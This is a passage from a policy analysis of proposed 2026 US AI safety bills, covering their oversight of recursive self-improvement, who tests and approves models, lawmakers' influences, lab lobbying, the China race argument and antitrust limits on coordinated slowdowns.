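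The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses recursive self-improvement. Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. If Strong AI depends on such research, the Act could delay it for a long time without banning it.

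Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, put the proposal forward in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), dated 19 November. Maloy's support makes it the only one of the three proposals with formal backing from both parties. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the proposal in December 2026, those measures would not have applied until the middle of 2028.

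All three proposals give the most direct power to people who can test AI systems, mainly engineers and security specialists. The proposals differ more over who should employ these testers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers because he thinks the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. Capitol Releases carries his comment on an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. Competition could make verifiers better at finding faults, but if AI companies choose whom to hire, it could also reward verifiers who find fewer. Government evaluators avoid that conflict of interest, though the government may struggle to match frontier labs' salaries.

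Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. Lazar and Nelson might approve of separating that decision from the testing, but leaving it to one presidential appointee does little to involve the rest of society. A philosopher or a labour economist could still influence the safety standards if the Commerce Department asked for advice. The bill would also give judges and lawyers some power by making developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people.

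### What lawmakers say influenced them

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the clearest documented case of AI workers influencing a bill. Rep. Whitesides's office describes it as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the lab employees' statement. The bill would have CAISI monitor how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. This would help governments see what is happening, as the signatories wanted, but would not slow developers down.

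Sanders has also cited AI researchers' warnings as a reason for the federal government to act. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) writes that he spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in his home state of California, and that he had been hearing about an existential threat to humankind for years. Schiff does not say there which parts of his bill, the MONITOR Act, came from those he consulted. He introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

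Other credits are even vaguer. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improving the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That description could include historians or refer only to engineers. Lawmakers plausibly hear more from AI researchers than from humanities scholars, since AI companies have lobbyists and many of their employees are in California, but these statements alone can't confirm it.

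AI companies also try to shape legislation directly. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic had presented itself as the company that would accept tough regulation. The draft is good evidence that Anthropic tried to influence Congress, but Hashim's view that business interests had won out over safety is an inference about motives. The episode also shows why a lab researcher's worries and her employer's lobbying should be counted separately.

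### The race with China and the risk of collusion

The Trump administration's main argument against slowing down is competition with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios. At the United Nations later that month, Trump attacked efforts to control AI as a globalist scheme. He also complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and said his own name for it would be "superintelligence". Using the word for all AI could make it harder to explain what a ban on superintelligence would cover.

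Bessent's argument depends on a prediction about what China would do. He could be right about a pause that only the United States observed, but is less obviously right about a treaty that bound both countries. Sanders's bill would require the government to seek such a treaty, which he compares to the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Engineers and philosophers have no special knowledge of whether China would comply. The foreign policy specialists in the Council on Foreign Relations survey might, but they mostly expected AI rules to remain fragmented.

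The administration has nevertheless accepted some control over the labs. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of what the administration already does, and report that a White House body has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Officials can therefore reject a slowdown and still check the models companies build.

US antitrust law may also keep AI companies from slowing down together. Each company can decide how fast to work, but rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The subscribers would have to show that the companies had an agreement, not just that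 their leaders held the same opinion.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work didn't have to wait for one. The lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives against coordinating, whatever their researchers believe about the risk of extinction. A law that limited every lab's pace would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.
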